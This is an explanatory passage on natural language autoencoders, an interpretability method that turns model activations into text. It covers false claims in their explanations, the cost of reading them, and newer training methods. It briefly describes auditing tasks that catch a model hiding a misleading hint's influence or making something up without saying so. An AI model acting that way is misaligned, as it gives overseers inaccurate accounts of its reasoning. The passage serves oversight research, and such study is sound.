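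Reconstruction favours true statements to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which statements in a given explanation were false. They recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to statements that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

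This advice suits an investigator looking for leads, who loses only some time by following a false one, but not someone who has to justify a decision from a single sentence. Following it also takes a lot of reading. At about 500 tokens for each activation, a 1,000-token conversation would produce roughly 375,000 words of explanation, which would take 26 hours to read at 238 words per minute. The team therefore examined only 50 tokens from each response in the evaluations above. In one test, they missed suspicions that the model had stated elsewhere in the response.

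Later work has tried to change what training rewards. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, but they studied Claude models, while Chen studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus.

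Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, estimates which activations are compatible with an explanation instead of making a single best guess. Suppose one explanation implies that a number is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another implies that it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. But if the number is actually 1, only the first explanation is compatible with it. Rewarding explanations for making the actual activation probable kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details and bad writing.

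In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims through other changes to the method, which also let an NLA use activations from several layers and positions. They judged NLAs by their performance on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model had been influenced by a misleading hint or had made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every task early in training but later got worse on some. A developer who watched only the reconstruction error would have no reason to stop training when performance began to decline.
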